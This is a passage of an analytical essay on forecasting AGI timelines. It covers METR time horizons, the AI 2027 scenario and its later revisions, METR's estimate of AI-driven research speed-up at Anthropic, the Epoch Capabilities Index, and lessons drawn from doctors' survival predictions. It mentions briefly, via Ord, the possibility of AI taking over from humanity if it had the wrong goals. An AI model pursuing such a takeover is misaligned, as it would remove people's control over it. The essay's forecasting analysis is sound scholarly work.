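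Cotra's own forecast shows the effect over a shorter period. In *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, she recalls expecting a horizon of 24 hours by the end of 2026, with an 80% chance that it would be below about 40 hours. From Opus 4.6's 12 hours, even the slowest trend in the table would reach 38 hours by then, and the trend since 2023 would reach 68.

### AI 2027 and its successors

The *AI 2027* model, published in April 2025, extended METR's trend to the point where AI could do the work of the best programmers. It then estimated how much AI would speed up further AI research. Its runs produced a range of dates, and the scenario followed a run in which superhuman coders arrived in March 2027.

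Much depends on whether the doublings themselves get faster. If each takes 10% less time than the one before, the total time for infinitely many doublings is only ten times the length of the first:

T + 0.9T + 0.81T + … = 10T

If AI's time horizon takes 131 days to double from February 2026, and each later doubling takes less time than the last, the horizon would reach one year in January 2028 and become infinite in September 2029. With a constant doubling time, it would never become infinite. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) concede in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that people disagree strongly about this acceleration, that the disagreement can lead to vastly different dates, and that nobody knows what horizon would be enough to automate coding.

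FutureSearch (2025), a forecasting company that co-wrote the forecast, had expected superhuman coders to take about three times as long to arrive as the other forecasters did.

Lifland and Kokotajlo later graded the scenario against events, which tests it on data that nobody had when they wrote it. Some of the results were:

| Measure | Predicted | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software bugs | 85% by mid-2025 | 74.5% |
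| OpenAI's yearly revenue rate | $18 billion | about $20 billion |
| A leading AI company worth $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |

Lifland and Kokotajlo's overall figure, a pace of 65%, depends on how they combined the results. They averaged within categories such as revenue and computing power, then averaged the categories. A plain average of the individual predictions gives 75%, and the median is 84%. They prefer the 65% figure because seven of the 15 predictions were about computing power.

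The grade for time horizons also depends on what counts as the prediction. The horizon for 80% success grew at 1.04 times the pace in a central run of the model, but at only 0.66 times the pace in the graph originally published with the scenario. An error had made the curve in that graph too steep.

A reply to criticism on the blog Second Thoughts defends a grade of 17% for how much AI speeds up software research. It says the grade was so low mainly because the forecasters had since lowered their estimate of how much AI was already helping when they wrote the scenario. This explanation is reasonable, but it means they misjudged AI's effect at the time as well as its later effect.

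At 65% of the pace the scenario predicted, the progress it expected in the 21 months from April 2025 to the start of 2027 would take 32 months. The takeoff to superintelligence, which the scenario placed in 2027, would then run from late 2027 to mid-2029. By August 2026, Lifland and colleagues put the actual pace at 70% to 90% of the predicted one. FutureSearch's forecast corresponds to about 33%, so on these measures the scenario has been closer to what happened.

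The forecasters had meanwhile changed their dates twice. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model*, released in December 2025, put full automation of coding three to five years later than the original model, largely because it predicted less help from AI before that point. The forecasters then moved their dates earlier again. The table gives two of the forecasters' medians for the Automated Coder.

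| Forecast made | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| Around the start of 2026 | late 2029 | early 2032 |
| April 2026 | mid-2028 | mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 |

The AI Futures Project explains that, for the April revision, Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to four, and the horizon he thought necessary, at 80% success, from three years to one. If the horizon grew as a plain exponential from three hours, the shorter doubling time would bring the date forward by about 16 months, and the lower requirement by another six. His median actually moved by about a year and a half, because his model is not a plain exponential.

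In August, Lifland and colleagues added a method that doesn't use time horizons. It uses "coding uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up programmers at AI companies, and assumes that uplift minus one grows exponentially. Kokotajlo's median inputs were an uplift of 2 at the time, a doubling time of five months, and an uplift of 20 for the Automated Coder. Uplift minus one must therefore grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.25 doublings, or 21 months, and puts the Automated Coder in May 2028.

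The starting value matters more here than it did for time horizons. The same calculation gives May 2029 if today's uplift is 1.2 and September 2027 if it is 4. Anthropic's staff reported a typical uplift of 4 in a survey, while METR's trials of programmers produced estimates of 1.04 to 1.2. The survey figure calls for caution because programmers in METR's first trial believed AI was saving them time when it was slowing them down.

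The three forecasters' distributions were much further apart in the later years than at their medians. Kokotajlo gave a 90% chance of an Automated Coder by April 2030, Halstead by 2050, and Lifland by 2070. They used the same model, so the difference came from the values each chose for it.

### A 4% event

The hardest test of the model came in November 2026, less than three months later. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated how much AI was speeding up AI research inside the company. A Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), gives the main figures. Anthropic's models had gained about 15 points a year on an internal index of capabilities before October 2025 and about 29 a year since, 1.9 times as fast. The confidence interval for that ratio ran from 1.5 to 2.8, and different assumptions about the difficulty of the test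 questions gave results from 1.1 to 2.9.

METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current extra speed. Since 80% of the extra 0.9 is about 0.7, this implies an AI-driven speed-up of about 1.7 times. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) reach the same figure in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. They report that even their most aggressive August distribution had put the chance of a speed-up that large by November at less than 4%.

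They concluded that the model had been wrong and listed possible reasons without settling on one. They kept using it, but discarded every simulated future that did not match METR's estimate. The remaining futures gave a median date of February 2027 for a "Superhuman AI Researcher", the point at which a company would rather lose all its human researchers than its AI ones. Because these futures came from the edge of a distribution that had just proved wrong, the date deserves little weight by itself. Simpler extrapolations gave dates from July 2027 to mid-2028. All the forecasters now expect the milestone in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down.

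How badly the model failed depends on METR's estimate, which outsiders can't fully check because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. If the true acceleration was 1.1, near the bottom of the range, the August distributions may have been fine.

Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, makes the opposite criticism, that the forecasts greatly overstate what AI can do. OpenAI and Google have published the lengths of research tasks that AI completes inside the companies. At an 80% success rate, estimates based on METR's trend were 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's, and those from the original *AI 2027* scenario were more than 110 times both figures. METR agrees that its tasks are cleaner than real work and that AI does worse on messy ones. A constant gap would delay the milestones without changing the trend. Naam reports that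 the gap is growing, which would be more serious because the doubling time would then be wrong for real work.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI's index combines many benchmarks into one scale. It estimates a difficulty for each benchmark and an ability for each AI model, choosing the values that best fit all the scores. It can therefore compare a new model with an old one even if they were scored on different benchmarks.

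In September 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the best score had risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. In November, it reported that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had set a record of 174, which was above that trend. The new record was five points higher than the previous one, a gain that would take about four months at the earlier rate. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tied it within days, so the score was probably not a fluke of one model.

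These results came after the trend was fitted, but they are a weak test of it because the record rises in jumps, so a new record-holder will often be above the line when it comes out. Using the index to date AGI or any other milestone also requires someone to decide what score the milestone needs.

It is more useful for detecting a change of pace. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that public models alone could show a single jump, at Claude Mythos, and no other change in the rate of progress. The faster pace is clear only when Anthropic's unreleased models are included. If Anthropic's internal points are comparable with Epoch AI's, the best score in November 2027 should be about 188 at the old pace and 203 at the new one. One more year of data should be enough to distinguish the two paces.

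Twice as many points a year may not mean twice as much progress, though. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that no measure of AI capability has equal units, as the Celsius scale does. Results also depend on which tests are used. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found acceleration on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics, where a computer can easily check the answers. It warns that progress may not have sped up elsewhere.

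### A growth model and what can be checked

Economists often model long-run growth as a loop, in which research makes an economy more productive and the extra output pays for more research. Davidson applies this idea to AI. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, divides the loop into three links:

1. More capable AI does more research work.
2. More research work adds to total research effort, which also needs computing power for experiments.
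3. More effort makes AI more capable.

Whether the loop speeds up depends on the combined strength of its links. Suppose each doubling of capability doubles the research effort, and each doubling needs 1.6 times as much work as the last. Each doubling then takes 1.6/2 = 0.8 times as long as the one before, and progress accelerates. If each doubling needs 2.5 times as much work, it takes 1.25 times as long, and progress slows.

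METR's assessment allows a partial check of the links. Davidson thinks a moderate gain in capability produced a large gain in research work, so the first link is stronger than he had believed. He argues that a twofold speed-up without a shortage of computing power rules out the strictest limits some economists had proposed for the second link, though a shortage could still come later. The evidence can't fully separate the first link from the third, because anyone who doubts that AI did much of the extra work has to conclude that a given amount of work now produces more progress.

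Nobody can yet check the model's most important output, whether progress would keep accelerating if computing power stayed fixed, because companies have kept adding computing power. AI has had no large effect on the wider economy so far, but we would expect that whether the large gains come only after AI has automated most research or never come at all. Davidson gives no new probabilities or dates in this analysis. He thinks it strongly favours earlier automation of AI research, but only moderately favours an accelerating loop afterwards.

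### Models and experts at the same dates

Long-range forecasts from models have usually given earlier dates than surveys of the same period. Most of the expert figures below come from Convergence Analysis's collection. The forecasts cover somewhat different milestones, so small gaps between their dates mean little.

| Year | Forecaster | 50% date |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | Expert survey, 99% of paid tasks | 2068 |
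| 2020 | Biological Anchors | 2053 |
| 2022 | AI researchers, all tasks | 2060 |
| 2023 | Davidson's model | 2043 |
| 2023 | AI researchers, all tasks | 2047 |
| 2024 | Metaculus, a public forecasting site | 2031 |

If AGI arrives around 2030, Biological Anchors will have missed by about 23 years and the 2018 survey by 38. The model was also easier to correct, because Crox could find the faulty input and replace it, while a survey answer of "2060" comes with no stated inputs to revise.

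The results are more mixed over short periods. *AI 2027* and the respondents to the AI 2025 survey both overestimated scores on SWE-bench Verified. The respondents predicted a top score of 88% by the end of 2025, and the actual top score was 81%. *AI 2027* slightly underestimated OpenAI's revenue, while the respondents' forecast of the leading companies' combined revenue was about half the actual figure.

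Neither models nor most outside experts predicted the speed-up that METR reported in November 2026. According to Mowshowitz, the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of 1.15 to 1.3 during the year, and METR's own team had not expected a substantial acceleration. Six weeks before METR's assessment, Anthropic had published a closer estimate of at least 1.5. Unlike the outside forecasters, it could see the results of its unreleased models.

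## Which medical lessons apply to AI forecasts

Daniel Kahneman studied errors in judgement, while Gary Klein studied experts who usually judge well, such as fire commanders. The two psychologists worked together for several years on when to trust an expert's intuition. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), they name two conditions. The expert's surroundings must contain reliable cues to what will happen, and the expert must have had enough practice, with quick and clear feedback, to learn those cues.

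Doctors have fairly reliable signs to go on, since a patient who stops eating and stays in bed usually dies sooner than one who doesn't. But few doctors write down their predictions and check them, which may be why they are better at judging which patients will die sooner than at predicting when each will die.

Kahneman and Klein place long-term political forecasts at the other extreme, because experts have practically no reliable cues for making them. AI forecasts fall somewhere in between, depending on the question. Most professionals are skilled at only some parts of their work, which Kahneman and Klein call "fractionated expertise". Weather forecasters, for example, predict temperature better than hail. People who get plenty of feedback on short-term judgements can easily become overconfident about long-term ones.

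| | Death of a hospice patient | An AI test score next year | Arrival of AGI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similar past cases | thousands | dozens, closely related | none |
| Wait for the outcome | days to months | up to a year | unknown |
| Agreement that it has happened | nearly complete | usually good | poor |
| Base rate | survival of similar patients | recent trend | depends on the comparison chosen |

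Laplace's rule shows how much the choice of comparison in the last row matters. If we count from 1956, 70 years have passed without AGI, so the rule gives a 1/72 (1.4%) chance for 2027 and a median wait of 71 years. If we count from 2012, when AlexNet appeared, it gives a 1/16 (6%) chance and a median wait of 15 years. A doctor can also choose the wrong comparison group, but she can discover the mistake by following more patients.

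The event being forecast is also unclear. In *Broad Timelines*, the Oxford researcher Toby Ord suggests three possible signs of "transformative AI": AI could take over from humanity if it had the wrong goals, AI has made half of all people permanently unemployable, or AI has doubled the pace of technological progress. One commenter replied that the first might come years after the other two, while another thought it would follow them quickly.

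In *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI*, Sempere quotes the psychologist Philip Tetlock, who found that experts' political forecasts were little better than chance five years ahead. Technology may be easier to predict than politics, because trends in computing power have been fairly regular. Sempere also cites a later study in which experts forecast slow-moving political variables 25 years ahead with a Brier score of 0.07. But if the events happened 8% of the time, someone who always said 8% would have done almost as well, scoring 0.074.

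### Twenty milestones, one cause

Hospice patients mostly die independently of one another. An epidemic or a new drug can affect many of them at once, but one patient's stroke doesn't make the next patient's more likely. A hundred deaths are therefore close to a hundred separate tests of a doctor's calibration. AI milestones are less independent, because a few companies reach most of them using similar chips and training methods.

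Suppose a panel gives each of 20 milestones a 50% chance of arriving within five years. Whether they arrive depends largely on a new training method, which has an even chance of working. Each milestone has an 80% chance of arriving in time if the method works and a 20% chance if it fails. So 50% is the right forecast for each milestone, given what anyone could know beforehand. The table compares this case with 20 unrelated milestones that each have a 50% chance.

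| Milestones that arrive in time | Unrelated | Common cause |
|---|---|---|
| 16 or more | 0.6% | 31% |
| 5 to 15 | 98.8% | 37% |
| 4 or fewer | 0.6% | 31% |

Someone who scored the milestones as unrelated would conclude, 63% of the time, that this perfectly calibrated panel had been badly wrong.

Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, show that a set of related estimates is worth a smaller number of independent ones. If every pair has the same correlation ρ, then k observations are worth

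k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

independent observations. In the example ρ is 0.36, so the 20 milestones are worth about two and a half. Adding more milestones of the same kind could never raise that above 1/ρ, or 2.8. Even with a correlation of only 0.1, 20 milestones would be worth about seven.

The milestones would still be very informative about the pace of progress. If 16 of the 20 arrived, the new method would almost certainly have worked, and forecasters should bring forward their dates for later milestones. But the arrivals would be weak evidence that the panel tends to be too cautious, because together they count as little more than one surprise.

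*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) argues that the recent shift to earlier AGI dates is more convincing because surveys, prediction markets and computing-power models, which it calls independent, all show it. However, the survey respondents, traders and modellers all saw ChatGPT and many of the same test results, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among three separate sources would be.

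### Forecasts that move the date

A doctor's prediction that a patient will die can cause the death if it leads doctors to withdraw life support. Kahneman and Klein give an older example of a self-fulfilling prediction. An early twentieth-century doctor often sensed which patients on his ward were about to develop typhoid, and he examined their tongues to check. He didn't wash his hands between patients, so he infected them and his predictions came true.

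AI forecasts can affect a whole industry. Sempere reproduces a 2023 post in which Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, wrote that Eliezer Yudkowsky, who is best known for warning that AGI could be catastrophic, had done more than anyone to accelerate it. Altman said Yudkowsky had interested many people in AGI, helped the AI company DeepMind get funding, and influenced the decision to start OpenAI. This is one person's opinion, and perhaps a taunt, but warnings about AGI could plausibly speed up its development in these ways.

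Critics suspect that commercial motives add to the effect. *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (2025) argues that stated AGI dates often reflect funding cycles and competition, and that calling AGI imminent helps companies attract investment and avoid regulation. In *The AI 2027 doomsday scenario has officially been postponed*, Marcus says scenarios like *AI 2027* are practically marketing materials for AI companies. The AI Now Institute's *The AGI Mythology* adds that talk of AGI makes it seem inevitable and gives governments an excuse to do nothing.

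People can also make a forecast wrong by acting on it. If a government expects dangerous AI in 2030 and restricts its development, the AI might not arrive until 2040. The forecast would then look ten years too early, although it might have been right without the restrictions.

By a rough estimate from the simplified Biological Anchors calculation, AGI would arrive about a year and a half sooner if extra investment made computing power grow 3.6-fold a year instead of 2.8-fold. Even if early forecasts caused all of that extra growth, they would have moved the date by far less than the decades by which experts disagree. More money also may not help if AGI needs an idea that nobody has had. A ban could delay AGI for much longer, so the self-defeating effect of forecasts could be larger than the self-fulfilling one, but there is little evidence on the actual size of either.

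Sarma and colleagues recommend asking how a timeline would change under different policies. Only one policy will be tried, so researchers could check only one of the answers. The same problem arises when doctors predict a patient's survival both with and without intensive care. Hospitals can run randomised trials to learn how predictions affect patients, but nobody can randomise the development of AGI, because it will happen at most once.

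### A median of ten years

If a forecaster's median for AGI is ten years and the hazard is constant, the chance that AGI has not arrived after t years is 2^(−t/10). This gives a 10% chance of AGI within 1.5 years and a 90% chance within 33 years. If five years pass without AGI, the median wait is still another ten years.

The hazard might instead rise as companies add computing power and researchers. If it rises in proportion to time, which is a Weibull distribution with a shape of 2, the chance of no AGI after t years is

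2^(−(t/10)²)

After five years the curve is at 2^(−0.25). It falls to half that value, 2^(−1.25), at 10 × √1.25 = 11.2 years, so the median wait from year five is 6.2 years.

| Hazard | 10% chance within | 90% chance within | Chance within five years | Median wait after five years without AGI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 1.5 years | 33 years | 29% | 10 years |
| Rising (shape 2) | 3.9 years | 18 years | 16% | 6.2 years |
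| Falling (shape 0.5) | 0.2 years | 110 years | 39% | 24 years |

All three forecasters would say "ten years", but they disagree greatly about the next five years. They would also react differently if five years passed without AGI.

The hazard can fall even while AI is improving fast, because of uncertainty about which methods will work. In *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, an interview recorded in July 2026, Ord says that if scaling up AI has not produced extremely powerful systems by the early or mid-2030s, more conceptual breakthroughs may be needed. Each year without success would then make the slower possibilities more likely.

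### Which practices carry over

**Probabilities at fixed dates** suit AI forecasts well if the event is clearly defined and the date is close. They avoid the ambiguity of "ten years", and researchers can score them once the date arrives. But researchers should also ask for dates, because the two ways of asking gave answers 17 years apart in the 2023 survey of AI researchers.

Short track records can also mislead when an event is rare. Sempere imagines a catastrophe with a 2% chance of happening each year. Until it happens, a forecaster who says 0% has a better record than one who correctly says 2%, and this has an even chance of lasting 34 years or more. Paying forecasters for accuracy doesn't fully solve the problem, because if AI made everyone enormously rich, a prize for having predicted it would be worth little.

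**Ranges** are as necessary in AI forecasts as in a patient's prognosis, but AI forecasters can't build them by multiplying the median. Doctors can, because many survival curves are close to a constant-hazard curve. If the median for AGI is ten years, the range from half to double the median is five to 20 years. The chance that AGI arrives in that range is 46% if the hazard is constant, 78% in the rising-hazard case and 24% in the falling-hazard case. AI forecasters should therefore state their 10% and 90% dates directly. A single arrival can't show whether those ranges were the right width, so the best available check is how often outcomes fall inside the ranges the same people give in shorter-term forecasts.

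**Averaging** forecasts helps only as far as the forecasters make different mistakes. If the errors of all 2,778 respondents to the 2023 survey had a correlation of 0.5 with each other, their average would be only about as accurate as the average of two independent forecasters. Sarma and colleagues point out that people with similar training, in the same organisation and with the same data, often reach very different conclusions. This disagreement is encouraging, but the average of widely differing forecasts can still be far too early or too late.

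When forecasters copy one another, the same opinion gets counted several times. To avoid this, the researcher Ryan Greenblatt usually states probabilities close to his own view, before fully adjusting for what other experts think, as he explains in a comment on *Broad Timelines*. Panels could ask forecasters for their probabilities before and after this adjustment, and average the unadjusted ones.

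**Combining experts with models** worked in SUPPORT because the doctors and the model were about equally good and made different mistakes. Kahneman and Klein list five requirements for using a formula:

- confidence that it includes the right variables
- a reliable measure of the outcome
- many similar cases
- enough benefit to justify the cost
- conditions that are unlikely to change and make it obsolete

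SUPPORT had all of these to a reasonable degree. Models of next year's test scores have some of them, but a model of AGI clearly has only the fourth. AGI has never arrived, so a statistician can't use regression to decide how much weight to give the model and the experts.

The forecasts can still be averaged, but this helps little when both are wrong in the same direction. If AGI arrives around 2030, the average of the Biological Anchors median (2053) and the 2022 survey's (2060) will be about 26 years too late. Experts can add more to a model when they know something it leaves out, as doctors do from seeing the patient and people do from using an AI company's unreleased systems.

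**Separating belief from public statement** is the easiest lesson to apply to AI because researchers can do it without waiting to see whether forecasts come true. If they could guarantee anonymity, they could ask AI company leaders what they believe and then what they would say in public, much as Lamont and Christakis did with doctors. The leaders' commercial interests make the comparison especially worthwhile, although a gap between the two answers would not show which was more accurate. Among the Chicago doctors, most of the error came from what they sincerely believed, so it would be a mistake to assume that errors in AI forecasts come mainly from dishonesty.

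### Why one multiplier won't work

Doctors often overestimate how long dying patients will live, but estimates of the error vary between medical studies, so there is no single proportion by which to shorten all AI timelines. Applying each study's correction to a ten-year AI timeline would give very different results.

| Source of the correction | Ten years becomes |
|---|---|
| Chicago, mean ratio | 1.9 years |
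| Chicago cancer patients, medians | 3.1 years |
| Eight pooled studies, medians | 6.9 years |
| British study from 1985, medians | 14.8 years |

Even if studies agreed on the size of doctors' errors, that figure would not carry over to AI, because the errors have causes specific to medicine. Some patients enter a hospice just as they suddenly get worse, and doctors may hope that their patients will live. Neither explains why an AI researcher would predict a milestone too late. The direction of the bias also varies within medicine, since doctors tend to be too pessimistic about healthier men's chances of living ten years.

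Recalibration needs many past predictions of the same kind, and it works only if their errors are consistent. The errors in past AI forecasts haven't been. The 2016 panel expected slightly too many milestones by 2023, researchers expected far slower progress in mathematics than occurred, and *AI 2027* predicted faster progress than occurred. A multiplier that corrected one of these forecasts would make another worse.

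Forecasters also change their own dates. In *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, Wiblin (2026) says he recorded a video about why many experts' timelines had lengthened over the previous year, but their views were already shifting back by the time he published it. If forecasters have already adjusted for past mistakes, applying an old multiplier corrects the same mistakes twice.

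Correction is more promising for repeated short forecasts, such as one group's yearly predictions of test scores, but even then the right adjustment can change within a year, as it did for *AI 2027*.

### The case for broad timelines

Ord argues that people should stop choosing between "short" and "long" timelines and plan for a wide range of dates. Well-informed experts disagree, and even those known for predicting early dates usually give substantial probability to late ones. His median for transformative AI is 2038, with an 80% range from about three years to more than a century. He thinks it could arrive within nine months, but doesn't expect it to.

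He takes late dates seriously for several reasons. AI keeps mastering tests, but nobody knows how many more abilities it will need. Companies can't keep increasing their spending on computing power at the same rate. Recent gains have been largest in mathematics and programming, where AI can practise on problems whose answers a computer can check.

The medical record supports a wide range, since even good doctors can't predict precisely when a given patient will die. It can't support Ord's particular range, because that depends on how the hazard changes over time. With a constant hazard and a median of 12 years, the 80% range would run from about two years to 40. Ord gives less probability to the next few years than a constant hazard would, and much more to the distant future. His range is also so wide that it fits almost any arrival date this century.

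Greenblatt makes the strongest reply in his comment. He largely accepts that the range should be wide, but thinks most people should still focus on early AGI because their work would make more difference there. He argues that few people are working on the problem now, the near future is easier to plan for, and early AGI would probably be more dangerous. He also expects work aimed at early AGI to help if AGI comes late more often than work aimed at late AGI would help if it comes early. He gives about a 50% chance that AI will fully automate AI research within five years.

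Suppose one project helps only if AGI arrives within five years, and another helps only if it arrives later. If the chance of early arrival is p, the first project is the better choice when the good it would do if AGI came early is more than (1 − p)/p times the good the second would do if AGI came late. Ord puts the chance of transformative AI within five years at about 20%, so the first project would have to do more than four times as much good as the second. At 50%, it would only have to do more good than the second. This comparison is rough because Ord and Greenblatt are forecasting different milestones. If the first project kept a quarter of its value when AGI came late, the requirement at 20% would fall from four times to twice.

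The disagreement is therefore partly about probabilities and partly about how much good each kind of work can do. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) challenges the second part of Greenblatt's case. It treats the neglect and greater danger of early scenarios as important, but doubts that they are decisive.

Ord agrees that work on early AGI has special advantages and that governments do too little of it, but he wants different people to prepare for different dates, according to what each can do best. International treaties, new organisations and senior government careers all take years to develop. By his estimate, the risk that AI comes too soon might cut the value of a five-year project by a fifth, or even by half. The project would still be the better choice if, without that risk, it could do ten times as much good as the alternative.

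This answers Greenblatt only if the current mix of work leans too far towards early dates, and Ord admits in *Broad Timelines* that the world at large has the opposite problem. Greenblatt's argument also weakens as more people follow it, because work on early AGI becomes less neglected. Where the next person should work depends on what everyone else is already doing, and we would not learn that from a better forecast of AGI.
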